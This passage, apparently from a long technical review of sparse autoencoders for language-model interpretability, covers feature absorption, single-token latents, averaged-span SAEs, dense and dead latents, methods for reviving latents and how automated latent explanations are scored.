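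Which total is lower depends on how common the child is relative to its parent. Without the factor $\rho^2$, the totals are equal when the child accounts for half of the parent's occurrences, and absorption has the lower total when the child accounts for more than half. Jin and colleagues derive a more general condition under which the list lengths discourage absorption. It held for 88% of the absorbing pairs they examined.

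The penalty cut absorption on Gemma 2 2B by about two thirds without harming reconstruction. OrtSAE, which only discourages similar directions, cut absorption somewhat less and left more latents dead. Jin and colleagues say that their penalty also gives the lowest absorption on two larger models, but their figures support this only for Qwen3-8B, where the rate was 0.2% with the penalty and 0.3% with Matryoshka. On Llama 3 8B, the rate was higher with the penalty (4.1%) than with Matryoshka (3.5%).

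A stronger penalty reduces absorption further but makes reconstruction worse. When Jin and colleagues doubled the penalty, absorption on Gemma fell from 5.9% to 4.3% and the output score fell from 0.963 to 0.952. They acknowledge that the penalty may suppress distinct features that happen to have similar directions. This could especially affect rare concepts if rarer features overlap more than common ones, as they do in the toy networks of Liu and colleagues.

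## Why do so many latents stand for single words?

The latent that took over part of "starts with S" in Gemma 2 2B fired on little except "short" and its variants. It is a token-identity latent, meaning that it fires mainly on one or a few vocabulary items, whatever the context. Such latents complicate the link between concept frequency and coverage. The threshold for Sonnet comes from concepts with one-word names, and a latent for the word alone could cover such a concept. If many latents are token-identity latents, a dictionary's coverage depends partly on which words are common.

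### Activations resemble their last token

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm propose an explanation based on how much an activation vector depends on the latest token. They ran about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens through several models, then ran each vocabulary token on its own to get its vector without context. In every model and layer they tested, a prompt's final vector was closest to the vector for its own last token in more than 20% of cases, counting variants in capitalisation as the same token. With vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more, almost no matches would occur by chance. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens alone usually gave a good approximation of the vector, although not of the model's predictions.

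Imbalance in the training text is the other part of the explanation. In OpenWebText, about 2,000 short sequences can be more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one. Common tokens and phrases also have a large effect on the activation vector. Frequency and size of effect both count towards the average squared error, so an SAE with limited room would reduce that error most by memorising these tokens and phrases.

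Dooms and Wilhelm looked for signs of this in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents per layer. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. At layer 8, 76% of latents fired on at least one token presented alone. Of the first 21 latents in that layer's SAE, they classed 13 as responding to a single token, such as "Pier" or "told", or to a set of them, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

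As the explanation predicts, the SAEs in layers 5, 8 and 11 reconstructed a single token's vector more accurately the more often the token occurred in OpenWebText. The trend was weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because common pairs consist of common tokens. In a series of increasingly wide SAEs, the narrow ones had too few latents to represent individual tokens, the medium ones had latents for groups of tokens, and the widest had latents for specific tokens.

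Presenting tokens without context probably exaggerates how many latents represent only single tokens. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge might fire on an isolated "Bridge" and still depend mostly on context in real text.

### A lookup table for tokens

If an SAE spends latents on memorising tokens, one remedy is to supply the token information separately. Dooms and Wilhelm add a table with one learned vector per vocabulary item to the reconstruction:

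$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{w}_t$$

Here $t$ is the current token and $\mathbf{w}_t$ is its vector. The encoder is unchanged and still receives the full activation vector. In earlier experiments, Dooms and Wilhelm removed the token directions from the encoder's input. Latents like one for the Golden Gate Bridge then tended not to fire, because they normally respond to "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in the right context.

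Each $\mathbf{w}_t$ starts as half the vector the model produces for the token alone, and the encoder starts at half its usual strength, so the two together roughly reproduce the input. During training, the table's share rose to about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and fell to about 0.4 in later layers of Pythia 1.4B. A table entry changes only when its token occurs, so the table needed a learning rate up to 100 times higher than the rest of the SAE.

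At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the tokenized SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, with about 25% fewer active latents. They also reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores 6 to 10 times faster. For Pythia 1.4B, the table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation vector. The Pythia SAEs trained on only 70 million tokens, so neither type had finished improving.

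| Layer of Pythia 1.4B | TopK | Tokenized TopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the table adds 50,257 vectors to a GPT-2 dictionary of 12,288 latents. In the forum comments on *Tokenized SAEs*, a reader asked for a test against an ordinary SAE with as many latents as the table and dictionary combined. Dooms and Wilhelm had not run a full version of that test, but they had found that a tokenized SAE with 6,144 latents beat an ordinary one with 49,152, which is a similar size once the table's vectors are counted. However, they stopped training after 130 million tokens, when the ordinary SAE was still improving slightly faster. The tokenized SAEs also tended to have more dead latents, sometimes twice as many.

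Fewer than 5% of the latents in the tokenized SAEs responded to only one token. It is less clear whether the latents that replaced the single-token ones are more meaningful. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents from each of five SAEs, without knowing which SAE each came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). With the lookup table, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ReLU. However, the public SAE, which has no lookup table, scored 2.5, so differences in training may matter nearly as much as the table. Dooms and Wilhelm call the scores preliminary because the sample is small.

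### A much lower count

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined 3.9 million latents from public SAEs for six models and found far fewer token-identity latents. They took each latent's 20 strongest activations and required all of the following:

- The strongest activation, $v_1$, is well above the next, $v_2$, with a gap $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1$ of at least 0.3.
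- At least 60% of the 20 activations fall on the same word or its variants, a share they call purity.
- The token is the start of a word, which they recognise by the space before it.

Cho and colleagues report that, by this definition, single-token latents make up 1.48% of latents in GPT-2 Small, 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. But for GPT-2 they divided the 364 latents they found in all 12 layers by the number of latents in one layer. The last column of the table uses all 294,912 latents instead, and the other rows show the effect of looser definitions.

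| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Word starts only? | Latents found | Relative to one layer | Share of all 12 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 52.3% | 4.4% |

Correcting the denominator makes the disagreement with Dooms and Wilhelm larger. Most of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. A latent for "weeks", "months" and "years" reconstructs common tokens but fails the purity test. Requiring a space before the token removes more than 90% of the remaining candidates, including word fragments and presumably commas and full stops, which are among the most common tokens. The gap test even excludes some perfect word detectors. For example, a latent that fires at strength 10 on every "told" has a gap of zero because its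 two strongest activations are equal.

The results by layer suggest that the strict definition misses many latents that depend on the token. Of the 364 latents that meet it, 331 are in layer 0 and only one is in layer 8, where Dooms and Wilhelm did most of their work. At layer 0, attention has not yet added anything from the context, so the activation vector contains only the token and its position. Every latent there must depend on one or both, yet only 1.35% meet the definition. The strict count is therefore best read as the number of latents with one sharply dominant word, and the estimate of 35% to 45% as the share with a large token component.

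The decline in larger models is also hard to interpret. Gemma's vocabulary is about five times as large as GPT-2's, but its dictionaries have only 16,384 latents per layer, so fewer words could have their own latent in any case. Within GPT-2, widening the dictionary eightfold raised the percentage from 0.8% to 1.48%, which agrees with Dooms and Wilhelm's finding that wider SAEs have more latents for specific tokens.

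### Which words get a latent?

Most single-token latents in GPT-2's layer 0 belong to words of middling frequency, which suggests that the SAE isn't simply memorising the most common words. Words ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency account for 66.5% of single-token latents and 26.7% of other latents, while the 1,000 most common words account for 5.7% of single-token latents and 20.4% of the others. Cho and colleagues tested whether single-token latents were distributed evenly over the vocabulary, in proportion to word frequency, or in the same way as other latents, and the data fit none of these distributions. They suggest that words of middling frequency are common enough to get their own latents, whereas the model handles very common words through context.

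These ranges contain very different numbers of words. For the 331 latents in layer 0, the percentages imply that about 1.9% of the top 1,000 words have a latent, compared with 2.4% of the next 9,000 and 0.2% of the other 40,000. So a very common word is almost as likely to have one as a word of middling frequency, and both are about ten times as likely as a rare word. The low figure for rare words fits a frequency threshold. But the allocation model predicts that the most common words all get latents before any rarer word does, and few of them have one. The gap test may be partly responsible, since a very common word occurs often and its two strongest occurrences are likely to be close together.

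### Removing a latent

A latent for a word might describe the activation vector accurately without affecting what the model does. To test this, Cho and colleagues subtracted the latent's contribution, $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, and measured the change in the score that the model gives the latent's token in its output. They needed a method of detection that worked for every type of SAE, so they selected latents whose directions point towards one token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, much more than towards any other's. (This method accepts at most 1% of the latents in a layer by construction, so its counts can't show how common such latents are.)

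Removing these latents lowered the token's score significantly more than removing random latents of similar strength in 178 of 208 layers. Most of the effects were small: only 13% of latents for content nouns changed the score by more than 0.1, compared with 38% for function words and 58% for numbers. Removing a latent in a late layer mostly changed the output directly, while removing one in an early layer disrupted the layers between it and the output.

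The score is an odd measure of importance because a latent for "told" fires when the model has just read "told", while the score is for "told" as the next word, which it rarely is. If removing the latent lowers the score, its direction affects the output, but the model might predict the actual next word just as well without it. Some of the effect also comes from direction alone. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, removing single-token latents lowered the score by 1.9 on average, compared with 1.3 for removing the other latents closest to the same embeddings.

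The result also depended on who trained the SAE. In public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and a related model, the token stayed near its original rank within the same layer after 96% to 98% of removals. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2, the figure was 62% to 71%. Other latents in the Llama SAEs apparently carry much of the same information.

### Waste, or a true account of the activations?

Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in June 2026 that many SAE features are "boring" because they track syntax or specific tokens. How much of a dictionary such latents waste depends on its width. One latent for each item in GPT-2's vocabulary would fill a dictionary of 24,576 latents twice over, but only 0.4% of one with 12 million. The real share may not shrink that much, because a wide dictionary may have separate latents for "the" in mathematics and "the" elsewhere. Gao and colleagues, cited by Dooms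 and Wilhelm, found that about a quarter of the latents in a large SAE formed a group that fired more strongly on particular tokens.

There is good evidence that activations contain the identity of the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm compared activation vectors from GPT-2 with the 50,257 vectors in a trained lookup table, and the closest table vector identified the current token 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the layer. An SAE that left out the token's identity would reconstruct the activations badly.

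But the sparsity penalty can make token information look more dominant than it is. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse a vector with two parts: a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a behaviour that varies from one text to another, such as reasoning. The cue lies along one direction with strength $a$. The behaviour has a typical total strength $b$, spread randomly over $n$ other directions. Even if the dictionary contains all the right directions, an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each firing strength and sets small ones to zero. The expected share of the behaviour's squared strength that survives is at most

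$$\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. With $\lambda = b/2$, the bound is 74% for 10 directions and 1.4% for 100. A cue with $a = b$ keeps 56% of its squared strength in both cases. The argument depends on the behaviour having no stable direction of its own, which is an assumption about the model that the proof does not test.

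Ma and colleagues selected latents that fired more on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these fired when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. For the remaining latents, a language model could write non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. The researchers selected latents by their single strongest activation in each text, which probably favoured latents for particular words. Even so, the results show how easily someone could think that a latent for the word "wait" represents reconsidering a plan.

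### Training on longer spans of text

Training a different kind of SAE on the same model can help show whether the model or the method is responsible. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) starts from the observation that the subject of a passage changes more slowly than its words. The method sets aside 20% of the latents as high-level ones, which have to reconstruct the vector without the others, as in a Matryoshka SAE. An extra loss rewards these latents for firing similarly on neighbouring tokens and differently on tokens from other texts.

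On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK, and its latents were considerably better at identifying the subject of exam questions. So the activations contained information about the subject that the ordinary SAE had isolated less well. In Pythia 160M, when Bhalla and colleagues changed the loss to compare each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy at recognising which question a token came from rose by 11 percentage points, and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10.

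A more drastic change is to remove most of the token information before training. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activation vectors over a whole turn of a conversation and train the SAE on the average. In a 200-token turn, a feature present on one token keeps 1/200 of its strength in the average and 1/40,000 of its squared strength, whereas a feature present throughout keeps its full strength. For an answer that wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9, this SAE activated a latent for incorrect answers to digit puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic.

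Averaging over a turn loses detail. Given descriptions of the active latents, a language model picked the right turn out of ten 73.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the best-performing version of an ordinary SAE. But it judged that the turn-averaged latents covered the turn's general characteristics more completely in 79.7% of comparisons with that version. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE had a larger error than if it had output zero. Der and colleagues also trained a nested version, in which half of the latents reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs each token. Its error on single tokens was nearly as low as an ordinary SAE's (0.167 against 0.162), but its latents described turns less completely.

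Averaging still rewards an SAE for reproducing whatever wording survives in the average. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two tasks on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a chunk's own average vector, while the Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average vector of the neighbouring chunk. The model processes the two chunks separately, so only what they share helps with the prediction. A third version combines the tasks. All the SAEs have 65,536 latents and use the same billion tokens of the Pile.

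In a random sample of 1,000 latents from each dictionary, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk latents stood for a stable concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. After Wang and colleagues removed cue words such as "wait" from passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another, Mean-Chunk recognised 66% of the passages, while the two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and a temporal one, recognised less than 5%. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE.

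Averaging over longer spans may not help with every rare concept. It should make an obscure disease stand out more clearly if a passage discusses it throughout, but it dilutes the name of a small town that appears once in 500 tokens as much as any other word. Averaging also leaves far fewer training examples. Der and colleagues got 266 million token vectors from conversations that contained only 1.58 million turns.

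## What are the latents that fire on most tokens, hardly any or none?

Some latents fire at rates that don't seem to match the frequency of any concept. A few fire on a third of all tokens, others fire once in several million tokens on passages with nothing obvious in common, and many never fire at all. All of these latents take up places in the dictionary that could have represented concepts. They also make rare concepts harder to study, because a working latent for a very rare concept can look just like one that has almost stopped firing.

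### The spread of firing frequencies

Bricken and colleagues used a histogram of firing frequencies as a quick check on their dictionaries. They drew it on a logarithmic scale because on a linear one nearly every latent would fall into the first bar. One histogram had two peaks, at about once in 100,000 tokens and once in 10 million. They could interpret almost all the latents in the more frequent group but almost none in the rarer one, which they call the ultralow density cluster. In the dictionary they studied most closely, 292 of the 4,096 latents fired on less than one token in a million, and another 168 did not fire on any of 100 million examples.

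Gao and colleagues found only one peak in the distribution of firing frequencies in their own dictionaries. The log frequencies roughly followed a bell curve, whose peak moved towards rarer firing as the dictionaries got wider. So a cluster of ultra-rare latents is not inevitable. But their training method intervenes whenever a latent hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, which tends to reduce the number of latents at the lowest frequencies.

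### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

A latent is usually called dense if it fires on more than one token in ten. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied dense latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Its figures imply that there are roughly 100 at the model's final layer. They make up less than 1% of the dictionary but at least ten of the latents active on an average token.

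Dense latents could reflect signals that the model carries on most tokens, or they could be a by-product of SAE training. To test this, Sun and colleagues took the dense latents of an SAE for the final layer, removed the subspace they span from the activation vectors, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not eliminate dense latents.

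This rules out the idea that an SAE produces dense latents whatever its input. It does not show that each dense latent is a feature, because a subspace that is active on most tokens could also hold many sparse features that the SAE has failed to separate. Sun and colleagues suspect this of some dense latents. They also note that dense latents fire together so often that a mixture of the model's own directions would reconstruct the vectors equally well.

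Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are the encoder and decoder directions. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. (Near-copies would score highly too, but they did not find any among the dense latents.) Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Such a pair can cover both directions along a single axis.

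They sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with that distance |
| Context | The subject a passage is currently discussing | Pushing the model along the direction changes the subject |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model's prediction is | Removing the direction changes the uncertainty |
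| Letters | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 tokens most promoted or suppressed share an initial |
| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word class predicts fairly well when the latent fires |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

Latents for sentence position and part of speech mostly appear in early layers, those for context in middle layers, and those for letters and entropy in the last layers. Position latents are unsurprisingly dense, since every token has a position and the model needs it to predict, for instance, when a sentence will end.

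The context latents have no fixed concept whose frequency anyone could count. In one text, a pair of them at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues pushed the model along one latent's direction, its continuation tended towards the subject that latent had fired on earlier in the same text. They asked a language model which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the language model couldn't decide in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. An explanation based on many texts would therefore probably miss what such a latent does.

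The entropy latents lie mostly along directions that have little direct effect on any token's score. Removing one pair's direction lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, making them more confident. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the step that rescales the final activation vector. This direction therefore seems to control the vector's size, and through it the confidence of the prediction. Other latents in the same group had a negligible effect on entropy.

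Dense latents also recur across dictionaries. Gao and colleagues looked at the densest latents in SAEs of several sizes for one layer of GPT-2 Small. The top two were always the same. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other fired on about 35%, more strongly earlier. The next densest was a latent for the first token, at about 30%. A latent for repetitive text, such as lists of dates, ranked further down at about 20%.

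The latent for the first token fires far more often than its concept occurs. Texts in these experiments were 64 tokens long, so only 1.6% of tokens came first, and about 95% of the latent's firings must have been on other tokens. Those firings were much weaker and looked meaningless. Gao and colleagues suspect they come from other features whose directions overlap with the first-token direction.

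Gao and colleagues report that the less dense latent of an opposite pair always seemed uninterpretable. They conjecture that it cancels out false activations of the denser one, which would make the pair a failure of optimisation. Cancelling requires both latents to fire on the same token. If two encoder directions are exactly opposite and equally long, the values $z_i$ and $z_j$ that determine whether the latents fire always add up to $b_i + b_j$, so both can be positive only if that sum is positive. Cancelling is thus an unlikely explanation for pairs with opposite encoders, including those that score highly on Sun and colleagues' measure. Gao and colleagues report only that the decoder directions were opposite, so some of their pairs may well work differently.

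The number of dense latents also depends on the SAE's design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents firing on over 10% of tokens in TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries than in Gated ones, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. The share of such latents fell close to zero in very sparse dictionaries. There is good evidence that models have dense subspaces, but weaker evidence that each dense latent corresponds to something in the model. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them.

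### Latents that hardly ever fire

Bricken and colleagues consider the ultralow cluster an artefact of training. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found a much larger cluster in an autoencoder trained on another one-layer model. About 60% of its 16,384 latents fired on less than one token in 10,000, although none seemed to be dead. Without these rare latents, the reconstruction still preserved 91% of the model's performance, down from 92%.

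Of these latents, 97.5% had almost the same encoder direction (cosine above 0.95 with the group's average). On one input, 95% of the group fired at once. Their decoder directions had little in common, so they responded to the same thing but added different vectors. A second SAE with different starting weights learned almost the same encoder direction (cosine 0.96), which suggests that the direction reflects something about the language model, though the replication does not explain what. When another SAE was trained with its weights kept perpendicular to that direction, a new cluster formed around a different direction.

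A reader's comment on the replication suggests that these latents are still dying. If a latent isn't useful, the sparsity penalty changes its encoder to make it fire as little as possible. The best direction for that has almost all activation vectors on one side, so every dying latent would move towards it, whatever the latent did before. If training forbids that direction, another may work nearly as well. The penalty doesn't push the decoder towards a common direction, which would explain why the decoder directions differ. Because a latent's weights change only when it fires, it dies more slowly as it fires less.

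This account fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that longer training kills off more of the ultra-rare latents. But it also implies that these latents should keep getting rarer, and in the replication they became more common after about 1.6 billion tokens of training. They also did not have the large negative biases one would expect of latents that training is switching off. The comment proposes tracking the frequencies of some rare latents without resetting them, which would be fairly easy to run as an experiment.

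Even if the explanation is wrong in detail, the cluster suggests several ways to tell a latent for a rare concept from one that has nearly died:

| Check | Latent for a rare concept | Nearly dead latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ | Close to 1 | Scattered around 0 |
| Encoder direction | Its own | Shared with many other rare latents |
| Text that mentions the concept often | Fires often | No text makes it fire reliably |
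| Further training | Frequency settles | Frequency may keep changing |

The product in the first row should be near 1 because adding one unit of $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the activation vector should raise the latent's firing strength by about one unit. Bricken and colleagues found that this product, together with the frequency and the bias, clearly separated the two groups. For very rare latents, the test with chosen text is probably the most informative, because a random sample gives few examples to judge by. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would fire only about ten times in a random sample of 100 million.

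A cut-off based on frequency alone only makes sense relative to the dictionary's size. The rule for Claude 3 Sonnet implies that a dictionary with 4,096 latents should have an even chance of covering a concept that occurs once in about 4,000 tokens. A latent that fires less than once in a million tokens is therefore suspicious in a dictionary that small, but it could plausibly represent a real concept in one with 12 million alive latents.

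Artificial data removes this ambiguity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many apparently dead latents in their sparsest SAEs still fired occasionally, but less often than once in the million samples they checked. The rarest feature in their data occurs far more often than that, so these latents cannot have been tracking any single feature properly. They conclude that training had settled into a poor solution.

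### How a latent dies

A latent affects the reconstruction only through the product $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$. When $f_i$ is zero, a small change to $\mathbf{d}_i$ doesn't affect the loss. Neither does a small change to the encoder, unless it makes the latent fire. If $f_i$ is zero on every input, the latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and can't improve.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that many latents are in this position before training starts. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the average activation vector. With the biases at zero,

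$$z_i = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{e}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Only the second term depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate starts at −10, and no input will bring it above zero. A latent with a weight of +0.01 starts at +10 and fires on every input. In a TopK dictionary, latents with large positive offsets also take all k places, so those with smaller positive offsets are never selected.

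Let $\gamma$ be the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Simon and colleagues derive that the share of latents that start with a negative $z_i$ on every input is about

$$\Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. This gives almost none for $\gamma = 1$, 8% for $\gamma = 3$ and 39% for $\gamma = 15$. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured share, and of 0.89 with the share shut out by TopK. GPT-2 has a $\gamma$ below 1, while the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 has one of about 15, and with the same settings about 72% of its latents were dead.

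But a large average is probably not the main reason dictionaries for language models have dead latents. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries without dead latents for every language model they tried. Dead latents were common in much wider dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 2 million for GPT-2 Small when it was trained without countermeasures. Even with Anthropic's training methods, only 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary were alive.

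This is partly because wider dictionaries use each latent less often. If the number of active latents per token stays the same, a dictionary with 100 times as many latents uses each one 100 times less often on average. Gao and colleagues found that for GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the reconstruction error to settle grew only as the width to the power of about 0.65, or 20-fold for a 100-fold increase in width. Each latent then gets a fifth as many updates. They note that this trend can't continue indefinitely, since the updates per latent would approach zero. Directions for rare features are already slow to learn, so a shortage of updates affects them most.

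*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that sparser SAEs took much longer to revive dead latents, particularly when they were wide, and that some of the sparsest never finished.

Latents can also start out in directions where activations vary little. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how evenly activation vectors spread across their available dimensions. Attention layer outputs, which carry information between tokens, effectively used about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for the model's main activation vectors. Public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B had more dead latents where this share was lower.

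Some latents may die because they nearly duplicate others. Michaud and colleagues speculate that this explains the near-duplicate pairs in Gemma Scope in which one latent didn't fire for over 250 million tokens. The SAE may have begun to tile a manifold until two latents got so close that training killed one to reduce the number of active latents. If so, the SAE lost a latent but can still represent the concept. But such pairs are far too few to account for most dead latents.

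### Bringing latents back

At four points during training, Bricken and colleagues resampled (restarted) latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million tokens. They gave each one the direction of an input chosen with probability proportional to the square of its loss, which favored inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. They kept the new encoder weights small so that the latent would fire only weakly at first. Resampling produced more interpretable latents but also caused sudden jumps in the loss.

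The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues works continuously. It flags latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens and trains the 512 with the highest values on each input to reconstruct the error that the rest of the dictionary leaves:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is the flagged latents' reconstruction of the error. The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to training compute. Each latent's encoder also starts parallel to its decoder.

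The auxiliary loss cannot revive every latent. In the version that Simon and colleagues tested, a latent whose $z_i$ is always negative gets no gradient from the auxiliary loss either. It recovers only once the SAE has learned to subtract the average vector from its inputs, which takes a very long time when the average is large. Simon and colleagues therefore subtract the average from the start. Bricken's and Gao's teams had already done this, but without explaining when it matters. Wang and colleagues instead start all latents within the directions where the activation vectors vary most. They combine this with SparseAdam, an optimiser that doesn't change a latent's weights when the latent gets no gradient.

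The table includes results from *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which trains small dictionaries on text embeddings for medical search. ESM3 is a protein model.

| Remedy | Dictionary | Dead without it | Dead with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auxiliary loss | Gemini embeddings, 9,216 latents, 64 active | 29% | 0.4% |
| Auxiliary loss | Gemini embeddings, 9,216 latents, 128 active | 14% | 2% |
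| Auxiliary loss | ESM3, layer 24 | About 75% | About 25% |
| Subtracting the average | ESM3, layer 24 | About 75% | Near 0% |
| Starting in active directions, with SparseAdam | Llama 3.1 8B attention outputs, 1 million latents | 87% | Below 1% |

Subtracting the average doesn't always prevent dead latents. In the genomic model Evo 1, four of 4,096 dimensions account for 99% of the variance, and 58% of latents were still dead after training. Rescaling the data so that all directions varied equally reduced that share to zero.

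These remedies can damage latents for rare concepts, because they treat latents that rarely fire as faulty. The replication reset every latent that fired on less than one token in 100,000, which by its own account prevented it from learning anything rarer. The auxiliary loss has a similar limit at about one token in 10 million. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary had about 15 million alive latents. If the rule for Sonnet applies, the rarest concepts this dictionary covers occur about once in 15 million tokens. A latent that fired only on such a concept would count as dead about half the time, and the auxiliary loss would then train it to reconstruct something else.

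### Do revived latents cover rarer concepts?

A revived latent should in principle learn something the dictionary lacks, because both resampling and the auxiliary loss direct it towards inputs that the dictionary reconstructs badly. But the auxiliary loss is also an average over tokens, so it favours whatever unexplained structure is most common or strongest. A revived latent will therefore probably learn the next most common feature rather than an especially rare one. If the remaining error comes from a common feature that the dictionary represents poorly, the latent may become another partial copy.

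The best evidence that reviving dead latents helps recover more concepts comes from ESM3. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 labelled biological concepts had a latent with an F1 above 0.7.

| Latents | Ordinary training | Average subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A larger number of alive latents doesn't fully explain the extra concepts. If about three quarters of the 8,192 latents in the ordinary dictionary were dead, it had about as many alive latents as the smallest dictionary with the average subtracted, yet it covered 73 concepts while the smallest one covered 100. Subtracting the average must also have made the alive latents better. A different way of rescaling the activations cut the share of dead latents to about 20% but covered fewer concepts than ordinary training.

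So a low share of dead latents doesn't guarantee good coverage, and some of the live latents can be near-copies, like those Choi and colleagues found. Simon and colleagues do not report how common the added concepts were. To find out whether revival reaches rarer concepts, a researcher could record which latents were dead at some point in training, identify what they represent at the end, and compare the frequencies of those concepts with the frequencies of concepts represented by latents that never died.

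## Are latents for rare concepts explained as well as those for common ones?

The threshold for Claude 3 Sonnet depends on automated explanations, so it could partly reflect how well language models explain rarely firing latents. This is hard to check because most studies of explanations leave out the rarest latents, and the usual scores aren't comparable across firing frequencies.

### Writing and scoring an explanation

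Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source pipeline that several later studies adapted. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 short passages with the firing tokens marked and asked for a brief description. They then tested whether a language model could use the description to predict the latent's firings in other passages. There are three common versions of this test:

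- In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.
- In detection, the model reads whole passages and decides which ones make the latent fire.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

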